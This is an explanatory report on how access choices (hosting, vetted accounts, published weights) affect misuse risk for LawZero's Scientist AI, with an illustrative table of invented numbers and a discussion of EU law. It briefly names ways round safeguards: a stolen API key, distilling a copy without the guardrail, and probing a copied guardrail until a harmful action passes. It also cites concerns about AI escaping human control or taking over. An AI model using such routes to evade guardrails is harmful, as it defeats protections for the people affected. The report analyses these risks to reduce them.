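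Identity checks are less useful when criminals take over someone else's account. In one case Anthropic describes, attackers stole an API key, which lets a program use a customer's account, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the customer's identity would not have revealed this, but a sudden change in the account's queries might have.

Hosting also does not fully prevent copying, because someone can train a new model on the hosted model's answers. Anthropic lists this technique, called distillation, among the seven kinds of misuse it investigates. A distilled copy of Scientist AI would probably be less accurate than the original, but it would have no guardrail.

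Vetted access gives fuller answers to a smaller group of people with a proven need. Guru and colleagues describe such a programme at Anthropic, which lets verified defenders continue with security work that could also help attackers. In September 2026, OpenAI limited the full cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers. LawZero could similarly exempt the fraud investigator from the ban on questions about agents. Vetted accounts would be easier to monitor because there would be fewer of them, but each would be more valuable to a thief.

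If a model's weights are published or stolen, its developer has very little control over how it is used. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to generative AI, reports that developers who keep components closed do so partly because they can't monitor downloaded models and have less control over access once they have granted it. Anyone with Scientist AI's weights could skip the guardrail, fact mode and the ban on questions about agents, because these are rules of the interface. If LawZero used the same weights to guard other AI systems, someone with a copy could also privately test harmful actions against that copy until one passed.

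This comparison of the three settings uses invented numbers. One in 10,000 members of the public has a harmful aim. Vetting excludes all of them, but thieves control one in 1,000 vetted accounts.

| Setting | Users | Users with harmful aims | Stopped by filters and monitoring | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, open to the public | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Hosted, vetted users only | 5,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
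| Published weights | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In this example, all the remaining risk from vetted access comes from stolen accounts, so better vetting would not reduce it. The two thieves might also do more damage than the ten members of the public, because they get fuller answers. The risk in the last row could only grow, since LawZero could not recall the copies.

The table counts people, but the harm they could add also depends on what they can already do without Scientist AI. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, and that this gap has been stable for several years. If so, and if Scientist AI matched the best closed models, keeping it closed would deny attackers that level of general ability for about six months, after which an open model could run the same wrapper. Six months might still give defenders enough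 time to fix weaknesses that the closed models had found.

If Scientist AI were more than six months behind the frontier, attackers would gain little general ability from it. They might still want its calibrated probabilities, which open models could take more or less than six months to match. The six-month figure is a commentator's round estimate for AI in general, so it does not settle how long that would take.

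The same post argues that the lag would limit the threat of an AI takeover, because well-aligned closed models would have time to prepare. It presents human misuse as a greater concern, because a criminal needs only a model that is good enough for the crime.

### LawZero's plans and the law

In his founding statement for LawZero, *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio listed intentional misuse among the dangers that its research would help reduce. But the July 2026 safety case excludes intentional misuse, so protection against it depends largely on how LawZero gives people access to Scientist AI.

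LawZero has not stated in the March overview or on its research page whether it will publish the predictor's weights. Publishing a full Scientist AI would be hard to reconcile with the overview's position that access must be restricted. But LawZero may have reasons to share copies. Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025) reports that LawZero planned to start with open-source models and then scale up through partnerships with governments or other research institutions. Partners who ran the predictor on their own machines would need the weights, giving thieves another copy to target. According to Be Giant, LawZero also wants to give control of AI to the people who use and deploy it. A hospital, for example, might insist on running the guardrail itself to keep patients' records private.

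The first product, a guardrail, could be much less exposed to misuse than the full predictor. It only has to return a verdict to allow or block an action, so LawZero could withhold the probabilities and explanations. The organiser could not plan a conference with such verdicts, because the guardrail would allow a useless e-mail as readily as a useful one. If LawZero made the guardrail by fine-tuning an open model, publishing it might add little exposure to misuse, since anyone could already download the original.

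Bengio has also worked on making open models safer. His publications, listed on the research organisation FAR.AI's page *Yoshua Bengio*, include a 2025 paper that identifies sixteen technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The paper argues for openness in research methods and evaluations as well as in weights.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes two possible safeguards for published models: tamper-resistant architectures and "unlearning", which selectively erases what a model has learned. Unlearning is a poor fit for Scientist AI, because a guardrail that knew nothing about weapons could not recognise a step towards building one. LawZero could instead keep the knowledgeable predictor on its own servers and publish narrower ones. Its researchers have suggested using a general predictor to train narrow systems with no expertise in hacking or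 persuasion. They proposed this to stop the narrow systems from escaping human control, but it could also make them safer to publish.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes deciding how openly to release each model based on its demonstrated safety and the risks of the setting. Under this approach, the theorem about hidden goals would not be enough to justify publishing Scientist AI, because the theorem assumes that the guardrail is running. Testers would have to give skilled people the bare predictor and a good wrapper, then measure how much more harm they could do with these than with the best open model.

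Current law leaves much of this to the developer. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to keep the models secure, even if they publish the weights. It does not prohibit publishing weights as such or specify who may query a model. Transformer calls for standards that set clear thresholds for open release. LawZero can restrict access to Scientist AI on its own, but it needs governments to regulate access. To protect people from wrappers, those regulations would also have to cover any open model that could replace Scientist AI in the same program.
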